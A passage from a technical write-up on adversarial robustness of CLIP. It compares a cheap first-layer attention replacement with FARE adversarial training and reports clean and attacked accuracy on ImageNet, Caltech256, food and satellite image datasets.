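where $h$ is the layer's normal output. The rest of CLIP stays as it was. With $A$ fitted to 2,000 attacked images, the model reportedly keeps 64.0% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, 16 points more than XCiT-L12 after full adversarial training. A result that good for so little training calls for an independent attack computed through the finished defence.

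The modified CLIP's clean accuracy is informative whatever the attack. FARE's adversarial training lowered CLIP's average clean accuracy from 69.8% to 56.2%. CLIP kept 64.5% when its first layer used a fixed matrix taken from FARE, with no contribution from the original attention output ($\beta = 0$) and its other layers unchanged. Most of FARE's loss therefore comes from changes elsewhere in the network, and CLIP can do without image-dependent attention in its first layer with a moderate loss of accuracy.

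The loss in accuracy varies with the images. In a test of the fixed matrix without the blur, accuracy stayed level on Caltech256 (88.1% before, 88.3% after) but fell from 90.8% to 84.1% on photographs of food and from 54.8% to 42.2% on satellite images. CLIP can do without its early attention for everyday objects, but that attention seems to carry useful detail where texture matters more.
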